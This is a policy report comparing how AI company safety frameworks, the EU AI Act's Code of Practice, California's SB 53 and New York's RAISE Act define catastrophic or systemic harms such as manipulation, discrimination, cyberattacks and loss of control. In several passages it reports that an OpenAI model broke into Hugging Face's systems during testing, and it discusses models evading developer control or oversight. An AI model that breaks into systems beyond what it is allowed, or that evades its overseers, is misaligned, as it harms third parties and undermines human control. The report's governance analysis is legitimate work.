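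It is harder to explain why persuasion isn't on the research list. OpenAI created that list for capabilities that fail the tests but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. It could have moved persuasion there, as it did with nuclear weapons, and continued to develop threat models without committing to a threshold. OpenAI gave no separate reason for leaving persuasion off the list.

Mowshowitz accepted that other teams at OpenAI, and society at large, should deal with moderate persuasion risks. He objected to dropping the higher levels too, because the purpose of a preparedness framework is to track dangers long before they become problems. The objection is strong because tracking takes fairly little effort. OpenAI could have kept testing for persuasion even if it thought no model was close to causing severe harm, just as it tracked biological risks when it believed its models could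 not yet pose severe ones.

### Why Google DeepMind added manipulation

Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its list on 22 September 2025, in version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. A model reaches the threshold only if people could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", and severe harm could reasonably result.

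In a brief explanation, Flynn, King and Dragan wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that the addition built on the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people, and that the company would invest in measuring the risk better. When Axios asked what the company was doing about the danger, a representative said that it continued to track the capability and had developed new evaluations with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

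The current version still describes the threshold as exploratory and subject to substantial change. But before Google releases a model that reaches the threshold, staff have to assess the remaining risk, write a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) and get internal approval.

Google DeepMind agrees with OpenAI that manipulation is different from a biological attack, citing the "lower velocity of harm" and society's ability to defend itself. It uses these points to argue against the most expensive security for the model's weights, but keeps its threshold for manipulation. OpenAI's framework has no equivalent way to list a slow harm and require less protection against it. Under its tests, slowness can disqualify a harm altogether.

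Google DeepMind's framework doesn't say which contexts count as high-stakes, and it still doesn't define severe harm. In April 2026 the company introduced a lower tier of thresholds for harm that is "significant" but not severe. It applied this tier to CBRN weapons and to models that could evade oversight, but not to manipulation. A model that did significant but not severe damage to public debate might therefore not reach any threshold.

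Google DeepMind may also compare its model with models competitors have already released, so OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion could make it easier for Google to release a manipulative model.

### Experiments on manipulation

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published the results of nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes the design. The researchers recorded participants' views on a subject, then randomly assigned them to one of three groups. One group used no AI, one talked to a model instructed to manipulate them, and one talked to a model without explicit instructions to do so. Afterwards the researchers measured participants' attitudes again, tested whether their behaviour had changed, and told them what the study had been about.

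One set of tests used simulated investment decisions, and another tracked which dietary supplements people preferred. The AI was least effective at harmful manipulation on health topics, and success in one area did not predict success in another. The researchers also counted manipulative tactics in the transcripts and found that the models used them most when told to.

Random assignment helps the researchers separate the effect of the AI from other reasons people change their minds. The study also usefully measured behaviour, since someone can report a new opinion without acting on it. But King's account gives no effect sizes, so readers can't tell whether the models moved many people or only a few. The study as she describes it ends shortly after the conversation, with no later check on whether the change lasted. King also cautions that behaviour in a laboratory doesn't necessarily predict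 behaviour elsewhere.

Because success in one area didn't predict success in another, nobody can infer from a test on supplements how well a model would manipulate voters in an election. King writes that the company is still working out how to study discussions of deeply held personal beliefs ethically. The most relevant experiments may be the hardest to justify, because a realistic test of election manipulation would mean trying to deceive voters about something that matters.

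Even a precise estimate of how much a model persuades people wouldn't settle whether a framework should list manipulation. If a model changed the votes of 2% of the 10 million voters who discussed an election with it, that would be 200,000 votes, enough to decide a close race. Under OpenAI's definition, this would count only if the election result led to enough deaths or economic damage. Under Google DeepMind's, someone would have to decide whether changing the winner was a severe harm.

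The evidence therefore does little to explain why the two companies made opposite decisions. Neither justified its decision with an estimate of how persuasive its models were, and the March 2026 results came after both decisions. Google DeepMind had earlier research to build on, which may have made the harm look easier to measure. But the companies mainly disagree about what a framework is for. OpenAI reserves its framework for harms that fit its definition of severe, while Google DeepMind was willing to provisionally include a slower and less well understood harm.

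Regulation may also have played a part, since the EU's code of practice covers harmful manipulation. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI's staff, OpenAI and Anthropic have published separate documents to meet their legal obligations, while Google DeepMind appears to rely on its main framework. A company with one document has more reason to include every harm that regulators care about. However, Flynn and colleagues don't mention this motive.

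### Who can change the lists now

Meta's Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk confirm each new version of the framework. The company holds workshops to look for new catastrophic outcomes, with outside experts "where relevant", and promises to publish a justification for every change. In the April 2026 change log, Meta recorded that it had added loss of control to the framework, but did not explain why it had left this risk out the year before.

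The same update changed both the test for the top level and the responses to reaching a threshold. In 2025 a model had to "uniquely enable" a threat scenario to reach the top level. Now it is generally enough that continued development could "substantially contribute" to one, so more models qualify and a harm is more likely to trigger a response. But Meta also replaced the instruction to stop development with "develop with mitigations", and "do not release" with "deploy with mitigations". The new responses sound less drastic, though the change may be smaller than it looks, since the old policy also let work resume once the safeguards were adequate.

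Google DeepMind reviews its framework at least once a year, and unnamed "appropriate corporate governance bodies" then examine the new version. The GovAI review praised the lower tier of thresholds and the stronger security in version 3.1. It criticised the company for not specifying who can block a release or when outside experts have input, and argued that the company could better justify its thresholds.

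OpenAI may soon change its list of harms. On 18 August 2026 the company said that it was rewriting its framework because the document, most of which dated from 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, gave two reasons for the timing. OpenAI had found that its Astra model might have reached the upper threshold for cyberattacks, and another of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Both reasons concern cyberattacks, which were already on the list.

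On 1 September OpenAI was still using its April 2025 framework. In *Path to Astra*, the company concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the upper cyber threshold and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement framework by early December.

The episode illustrates how a company's obligations depend on which harms its framework lists. OpenAI paused work on Astra because its framework had a cyber threshold and the company believed the model might have reached it. Anthropic's policy has no such threshold, so a similar finding there would not automatically require any action. OpenAI's framework would not have required a pause if Astra had instead been exceptionally good at political manipulation.

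It is also unclear who at OpenAI is responsible for the list as a whole. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in late July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered the report and then added OpenAI's denial. A spokesperson said the team still existed and that leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story.

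Both sides agree that senior staff are responsible for particular subjects. The three subjects the spokesperson named are the three categories OpenAI already tracks. If those are the only subjects assigned, each tracked category has a senior person to argue for it, but persuasion has none.

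## The European Union's Code of Practice

OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind each decide for themselves what a severe harm is. In the European Union, they also have to work with lawmakers' definition. The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Based on that definition, the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted between September 2024 and July 2025, names four harms and sets out a procedure for finding others. The first draft named more harms, including large-scale discrimination.

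### The legal definition

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, the final text, take three essential conditions from Article 3(65) of the Act:

- The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
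- The impact can spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer to the companies that build products on the model and the people who use them.

The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or financial loss. Under the Act, unlike under OpenAI's framework, a violation of fundamental rights can be enough. Speed and irreversibility strengthen the case for calling a risk systemic, but a slow or reparable harm can also qualify.

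The first condition is closer to the companies' tests. Developers usually count only net-new risk, and a strict reading of "specific to" could likewise exclude any harm that weaker models also cause. A looser reading could include harms that weaker models cause on a small scale and advanced models cause on a very large one. The European Commission's *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage of the Act, partly supports the looser reading because it describes systemic risks as increasing with both capabilities and reach. Its examples include harm to democratic processes and the spread of discriminatory content.

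Lawmakers left the detailed list to a code of practice. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that refuses to sign must still assess systemic risk and show by other means that it complies with the Act.

### Who wrote it

The Commission's AI Office chose thirteen chairs and vice-chairs to write the Code, including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. It selected them for their expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interests, and for a balance of gender and nationality. About 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil society could comment at meetings and in writing. The chairs held separate workshops with the companies that develop the models.

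Participants sent 427 responses to an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second, according to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025). The AI Office published the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) on 14 November 2024 and gave participants two weeks, until noon on 28 November, to comment. In the *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), respondents had 500 characters to explain what makes a risk systemic and another 500 to propose additions to the list of systemic risks, compared with 2,000 for questions about copyright.

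Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) described a split among participants. Some praised the process as inclusive but thought its speed and the technical knowledge it required kept people out. Large companies can pay staff to follow such a process full time, which few small charities can do.

### Four texts in eight months

The table shows how the drafts treated eight harms. "Mandatory" means every signatory must assess the harm as a systemic risk. "Consider" means signatories must ask whether the harm is a systemic risk.

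| Harm | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Cyber offence | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Automated AI research | Mandatory | Under loss of control | Under loss of control | Under loss of control |
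| Manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Large-scale discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory if illegal | Optional | Consider |
| Privacy | Possible addition | Consider | Optional | Consider |
| Harm to democratic processes | Under manipulation | Under manipulation; otherwise consider | Optional | Under manipulation; otherwise consider |

The law firm DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* lists the six risks in the first draft. The draft's entry on manipulation was largely about democracy. Mondaq's *European AI Office publishes first draft general-purpose AI code of practice* summarises it as a risk to democratic values and human rights from mass disinformation and loss of trust in the media.

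*Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) merged automated AI research into loss of control, which was briefly renamed "loss of human oversight". It included discrimination only if it was illegal and caused by a model's own tendencies rather than by people misusing the model. One example was a model that many organisations use for high-stakes automated decisions.

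The chairs also published the considerations behind their choices. Some came from the Act's definition and others from the nature of the harm, such as its speed. Three were practical: whether major international guidance recognised the risk, whether a model developer could assess it, and whether anyone had already shown how to assess it. Like OpenAI's measurability test, these three favour harms that researchers have already studied. The chairs cited four documents as international guidance, including the interim edition of the report that Bengio chaired.

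The AI Office suggested in a note added to the same draft that the list might be better placed in the office's own guidelines than in the Code, because systemic risk has to mean the same thing for every developer, including those that don't sign.

In March 2025 the chairs cut the mandatory list to four risks. They put discrimination and privacy in an appendix of other risks "for potential consideration". A signatory had to assess one of these only if it could reasonably foresee that its model would pose the risk and the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Harm to democratic processes went into the same appendix, because the new definition of manipulation no longer mentioned democracy or elections. The new definition required that someone make a decision they would not otherwise have made, with significant harm on a large scale.

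The chairs said they had narrowed the list to focus on risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. They "strongly emphasised" that some of the risks they removed were serious, but considered them "better addressed" through other parts of the AI Act or other laws, such as the EU's rules on data protection and online platforms.

Rights groups objected to both arguments. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) argued that the scale of a model's impact should count, not just its novel capabilities. It noted that the Act lets the Commission write its own rules if technical standards neglect fundamental rights, and found it "perplexing" that the same neglect should be acceptable in the Code. The chairs had suggested that companies building products on a model were better placed to deal with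 some risks. In a joint letter that CDT (2025) published, civil-society groups replied that the Act requires model developers to assess every systemic risk, whatever duties it gives to others. They added that a short list of risks could mislead developers about what their models might do. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* criticized the demotion of discrimination as part of a wider case against the draft.

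Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act also wrote to the Commission that March. They called it dangerous and undemocratic to use a code to narrow a law that elected representatives had agreed on.

Later events give mixed support to the chairs' argument about other laws. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Gao (2026) describes amendments to the AI Act that, from 2 December 2026, ban AI systems for producing child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content. Those harms were also in the March appendix, so in their case another rule did follow. But the same amendments postponed the Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include hiring software, until December 2027. European law already forbids discriminatory hiring, but the AI Act's rules for catching it in software are not yet in force.

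### The final text and its procedure

On 10 July 2025 the chairs published the final version, with the same four mandatory risks but a stronger duty to look for others. Manipulation now covers distorted beliefs as well as behaviour, and the definition again mentions damage to democratic processes. Signatories no longer wait until they can foresee another systemic risk. They have to search for one, in three steps:

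1. The developer compiles a list of risks that could come from its model and be systemic, based on the five types of harm in the Act. It has to draw on examples that include discrimination, privacy, democratic processes, the environment and concentration of power. It also takes into account research, past incidents and relevant information from the AI Office and its scientific panel.
2. It analyses each risk against the three essential conditions and six "contributing characteristics", such as speed, irreversibility and whether the risk grows with a model's capabilities or reach. It also looks at possible sources, including the model's abilities and tendencies and the number of people who use it.
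3. It decides which of these risks are systemic.

The developer then works through scenarios, tests and safeguards for every risk that passes and for the four specified risks, much as in a company framework.

The Code also gives weight to the precautionary principle, especially where poor data prevent a complete assessment. OpenAI's measurability test has the opposite effect.

### Discrimination, step by step

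Suppose a developer is about to release a model that recruitment companies will use to rank job applicants. The developer can hardly leave discrimination off its initial list of risks in the first step, because the Code tells signatories to draw on examples that include non-discrimination.

The second essential condition, a significant impact, isn't hard to meet either. If the model screens 10 million applications a year, a tenth of them from one minority, and wrongly rejects an extra 2% of that group, 20,000 people lose a fair chance at a job. An employer with 500 applications would see about one extra rejection, too few to notice, so the developer is in a much better position than any single employer to discover the harm. The third condition is met too, since every product built on the model could inherit the same bias.

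The first condition, that the risk be specific to advanced capabilities, is the difficult one because the Code doesn't settle how strictly to read it. The developer could argue that the condition isn't met, since much simpler software also discriminates. A rights group could reply that employers hand over hiring decisions on this scale only because the model is so capable. The rights group's looser reading is more convincing in this case, because the model's capabilities turn a common fault into a mass harm. But if wide use were enough, almost any flaw in a popular model could become a systemic risk, and the word "specific" would exclude very little.

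The contributing characteristics don't determine whether discrimination counts as a systemic risk either, because the Code doesn't specify how many of them a risk needs. Discrimination grows with a model's reach, and the harm is hard to repair because rejected applicants may never learn what happened, but bias might decrease as models improve. The Code does list "discriminatory bias" as a possible source of systemic risk.

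The developer decides in the third step. If it accepts the looser reading, it must complete the full assessment before releasing the model. If it prefers the strict one, it has no further obligations on discrimination under the Code. It does not have to decide this for cyberattacks or biological weapons, because the chairs have already classified them as systemic for all developers.

Still, the procedure improves on the companies' own frameworks, which let a developer leave out a harm without telling anyone why. Signatories have to report their risk management to the AI Office, so an official can ask how a company dealt with discrimination. The public may learn much less. The second draft would have required companies to publish their frameworks and model reports, with redactions. The third draft and later versions require them to publish such information only where it is necessary to assess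 or reduce systemic risks.

### Complaints about access and overreach

In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, and its German counterpart LobbyControl published an investigation into the code's drafting, based on interviews and lobby papers. They concluded that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and weakened the rules (Euronews, 2025). They objected in part that the companies had more access to the process than other participants. The two groups also prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports their allegation that consultancies the Commission hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest.

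In June, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access at the end of the process.

The chairs disclosed the workshops with developers, listing them in their drafts among the main features of the process. It makes sense to hold such meetings because the companies know which tests are practical and will have to run them. But that knowledge doesn't make them better judges of whether mass discrimination is important enough to be on the list. If the workshops also covered the scope of the list, developers had a chance to argue about it that rights groups did not.

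Companies complained that the Code demanded too much. In a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU. The US mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to oppose the Code. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, businesses pressed the Commission in July 2025 to delay enforcement of the Act, but it refused at that time.

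Unlike some companies, Hugging Face did not want a shorter list of everyday harms. It wrote in *EU AI Act* (2024), its comments on the first draft, that speculative risks, as large developers define them, already took up too much of the list.

The second draft, which Meta attacked, was the last to list discrimination as a mandatory risk. This fits the campaigners' account that lobbying caused the change, but doesn't prove it. The chairs gave a legal reason for the change, and they kept manipulation, which Meta's framework did not list and OpenAI dropped from its own a month later. A list written to please the companies would probably have left manipulation out. The other three risks already appeared in company frameworks, so the final list requires less new work from developers than the first draft would have.

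### Who signed

The list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the list of systemic risks, and not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was among the signatories.

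Signing gives companies duties that their own frameworks don't. Anthropic has to assess cyberattacks, and OpenAI has to assess harmful manipulation.

Signatories must assign responsibility for managing systemic risks and for overseeing, monitoring and checking that work, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). OpenAI should therefore have someone in charge of manipulation risk. But because OpenAI meets its legal duties in a separate document, its main framework can still leave manipulation out.

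### Enforcement and revision

The duties for developers began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

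Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, what the companies had changed in response, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. These questions mostly concern loss of control and cybersecurity, and none is about whether a developer has looked properly for unlisted risks.

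Politicians and campaigners want the Commission to go further. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. In an open letter in November, three civil-society groups and two members of the Parliament called for full enforcement of the Code, including fines and removal from the market if necessary. They warned that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

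Gao reports that the Commission has opened a channel through which any person or organisation can report a suspected breach of the rules the AI Office enforces. A rights group could use it to argue that a developer had skipped the search for discrimination risks, but it would have trouble proving this without seeing the developer's confidential report. Rights groups have also gained a voice in the Act's Advisory Forum, which advises but doesn't make decisions. In November the forum elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology's European office as one of its two chairs.

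The July 2025 list was still in force in early December 2026. In the third draft, the chairs recommended a full review every two years, so the first would be due in mid-2027. They also wanted faster emergency updates, but only to prevent or limit large-scale irreversible harm. A new kind of weapon might qualify, while discrimination would probably have to wait for the regular review. The AI Office can act sooner without changing the Code, because signatories must consider relevant information it gives them when they compile their own lists of systemic risks. It could, for example, publish evidence that discrimination by advanced models is a systemic risk. Putting discrimination back on the mandatory list would require a revised Code, and under the third draft's terms, each company would have to decide whether to sign it.

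## Catastrophic risk in California and New York law

California's definition of catastrophic risk sets a minimum number of deaths, unlike the EU's definition of systemic risk, and that minimum is lower than OpenAI's or xAI's. The definition is in Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. The act requires frontier model developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a frontier safety framework, and the definition determines which harms the framework must address. New York has since adopted much of California's wording. In October 2026, a leaked bill showed that Anthropic wanted to use the same figures in federal law for a different purpose.

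### The definition, clause by clause

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets four conditions, and a catastrophic risk has to meet all of them:

1. The risk is "foreseeable and material", and comes from a developer's work on a frontier model or its use or release. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.
2. The model would "materially contribute" to the harm.
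3. The harm is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property, from a single incident.
4. In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, commits a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

Some summaries do not make clear that the last two conditions must both be met. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, for example, lists the casualty figures and the three routes as alternatives. Under the statute, a model that helps someone make a nerve agent poses a catastrophic risk only if the agent could foreseeably harm more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property.

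The first two conditions leave a lot to judgement. The act gives no probability for a "material" risk, so a developer has to decide whether, for example, a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough. "Materially contribute" is broader than Anthropic's 2023 wording, "directly caused", because it covers cases where the model is one cause among several.

Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries exceed the threshold, while 50 deaths alone do not. The financial figure covers property, including intangible property, but not economic loss in general. A cyberattack that destroyed $200 million of equipment and cost local businesses $2 billion in sales would exceed the financial threshold only if a court treated the lost sales as lost property.

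The three routes narrow the definition further. The weapons route applies even if a person is in charge throughout, but the cyberattack route applies only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang directed a model step by step through an attack on a power grid that killed 300 people, the cyberattack route would not apply, however much the model helped. A lawyer could argue that the third route applies because the developer had forbidden such attacks and the model therefore evaded its control, but a model that obeys its user is not an obvious case of evasion.

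The crimes on the list are murder, assault, extortion and theft. A medical model that mistakenly recommended fatal doses to 60 patients would not have committed any of them. The act doesn't explain how to judge a model's intent, although murder and theft both depend on it. The list also omits discrimination, surveillance and political manipulation, as well as automated AI research, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind all cover in their own frameworks.

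### Sixty deaths in one incident or in sixty

If a model acting on its own hacked into a chemical plant's controls and released a gas that killed 60 people, the attack would meet the severity threshold. If the model instead carried out 60 unconnected cyberattacks over a year, each on a different clinic and each killing one patient, none would meet the threshold because no single incident would have killed more than one person.

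The rule works the same way for money. A model that steals $1.2 billion from one bank overnight exceeds the threshold, but one that takes the same total by cheating 4 million people out of $300 each, in separate frauds over a year, does not, because its largest single theft is $300. The crimes in the act include theft by false pretences, so only the single-incident rule excludes these frauds. They are a diffuse harm, much like the mass scams Meta lists in its framework.

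The act does not define "incident". If the model used one software flaw to attack all 60 clinics in the same hour, a court would probably treat the attacks as a single incident. It is harder to predict how a court would treat a year of frauds that shared the same scripts and fake accounts.

There is a good argument for some rule of this kind. If 100 million people used a model and one in a million died because of its mistakes, 100 people would die, twice the threshold, although the risk to each user was tiny. Without the rule, a law about disasters could become a general product-safety law. But lawmakers could have addressed this with a separate, higher threshold for total deaths in a year, instead of a rule under which no total is large enough to count.

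The act's reporting requirement covers smaller harms. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and a single injury qualifies if it results from loss of control or stolen model weights. If a developer lost control of a model and 60 people died in separate incidents, officials could therefore receive 60 reports, even though the developer's framework did not have to address that pattern of deaths.

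### The three exclusions

The act excludes risks from information that people can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of broad, adaptable AI model that includes today's chatbots. This is a net-new test with a better baseline than some companies use. A developer isn't excused because a competitor's chatbot already gives the same dangerous instructions, so the baseline can't rise with each release. One gap is that someone could post a chatbot's answer on an ordinary website, which would then arguably count as a public source. The exclusion also covers only information, and a model that corrects a novice's laboratory mistakes provides something that a published paper does not.

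The second exclusion is for "lawful activity of the federal government". Suppose the American military uses a frontier model to plan an air strike that kills 200 civilians. If the strike is lawful, the risk of those deaths is not catastrophic under the act, whatever the death toll. The exclusion does not cover unlawful federal activity, state police or foreign governments, although the risks from their actions would still have to fit one of the three routes to count as catastrophic.

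The US Constitution limits how far states can regulate federal operations, which gives California a legal reason for caution. That is a weaker reason for exempting a private developer from assessing what its model might do when the federal government uses it. Whether a federal operation is lawful may also be disputed or secret, so a developer often couldn't tell in advance whether the exclusion applied.

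The third exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It adds little, because the definition already requires a material contribution.

### Where the figures and routes came from

Much of this wording goes back to Senate Bill 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. The version the legislature passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". This included mass casualties from a CBRN weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from criminal conduct by a model with limited human oversight. A single cyberattack or a "series of cyberattacks" could qualify, even if the model only gave precise instructions. The bill also covered "other grave harms" of comparable severity, so a new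 kind of disaster could qualify without an amendment.

Anthropic asked for changes to the bill, and legislators accepted some of them. The company wanted developers to be liable for catastrophes that happened rather than for the risk of one. *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that a developer worth $5 billion could pay for $1 billion in damage but not for $400 billion, so liability after the event would give it too little reason to prevent the worst disasters. The objection is sound and applies most strongly to the harms such laws address.

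Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and convened a group of experts. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. The next month, Wiener rewrote SB 53, previously a narrower bill, to incorporate the report's findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. None of the three recommendations specifies how many deaths count as a catastrophe, so legislators still had to choose the number.

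California legislators changed the state's frontier AI bill during the summer of 2025. In July the bill covered risks of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). It also required annual outside audits, from 2030, of developers' compliance with their own safety protocols. By September, legislators had changed the death threshold to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries and removed the audit requirement. The committee's September analysis describes other changes that narrowed the bill in response to opposition, including exemptions for public information, lawful federal activity and lost equity value. The enacted definition doesn't contain the equity exemption, so it is unclear whether a fall in a company's share price could count as lost property.

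Lowering the threshold from 100 deaths to 50 probably added little burden for developers, because a framework designed to prevent an engineered epidemic looks much the same at either number. Audits, by contrast, would have given outsiders regular access to the companies. Even after these changes, the committee recorded opposition from the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further.

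Anthropic broke with them in September, becoming the first large AI company to endorse the bill, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Anthropic said the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed, and it approved of the bill's exemptions for smaller companies. The legislature's findings also describe publishing a framework as an established industry practice.

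The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, compared laws and bills up to June 2026 in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found the same pattern across the country: the strictest state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had passed. The American bills it examined all set thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

A law based on existing practice is easier to pass and to follow, but it gives companies little reason to look for harms they have left out. SB 53 still extends some companies' lists of harms slightly. For example, Anthropic's main policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but the framework the company publishes under the act must cover them, at least when a model acts alone.

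### How California is carrying out the law

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to implement the act, with Scott Singer as lead writer. It describes a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check the companies' claims. The aim is to collect evidence for later laws, because acting too early could entrench bad rules and waiting could leave people unprotected.

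Several basic choices are still open, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. The Carnegie study argues that California needs more capacity to evaluate models, enough information about serious incidents, and a way to respond to AI systems that fully automate AI research. Such automation falls outside the act's three routes unless it leads to one of them.

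The Hugging Face breach illustrates how incident reporting rules could leave officials unaware of the near misses that would best help them anticipate future incidents. If a model broke into another company's systems during a test and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report this as loss of control, because that category requires death or bodily injury. It would have to report the incident if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk and that the test was not designed to provoke. Otherwise, the incident would probably have to involve more than $1 billion in damage to be reportable.

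Members of the public can also submit incident reports. Officials must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the first anonymised summary is due by 1 January 2027. The Department of Technology must review several of the act's definitions each year, but not the definition of "catastrophic risk".

Some people who studied the law now work for the agency that carries it out or for companies that must obey it. Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie study, has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services, and his co-writer Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has moved to Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the study, is now at OpenAI. The study discloses all three moves.

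### New York's RAISE Act, before and after

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California finished its own law. The two versions of RAISE differ in what they count and in what they require:

| Text | Severity threshold | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Mass casualties or, for some routes, $500 million in damage | Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk |
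| RAISE as passed, June 2025 | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk |
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident | Publish a framework and follow it |
| RAISE as amended, in force from January 2027 | Follows California | Publish a framework and follow it |

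The original RAISE Act had a higher death threshold than SB 53 but did not require the deaths to come from a single incident. If attackers had used a model to kill 120 people in 120 unconnected attacks, the total could have met New York's threshold but would not meet California's. New York's definition was narrower in another respect, because harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out. A terrorist attack that a developer could foresee but thought unlikely might have failed that test.

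Governor Kathy Hochul objected that New York's RAISE Act would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its text with California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes her compromise with the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) called her proposal a complete rewrite, though legislative leaders strengthened it before she signed the bill in December 2025.

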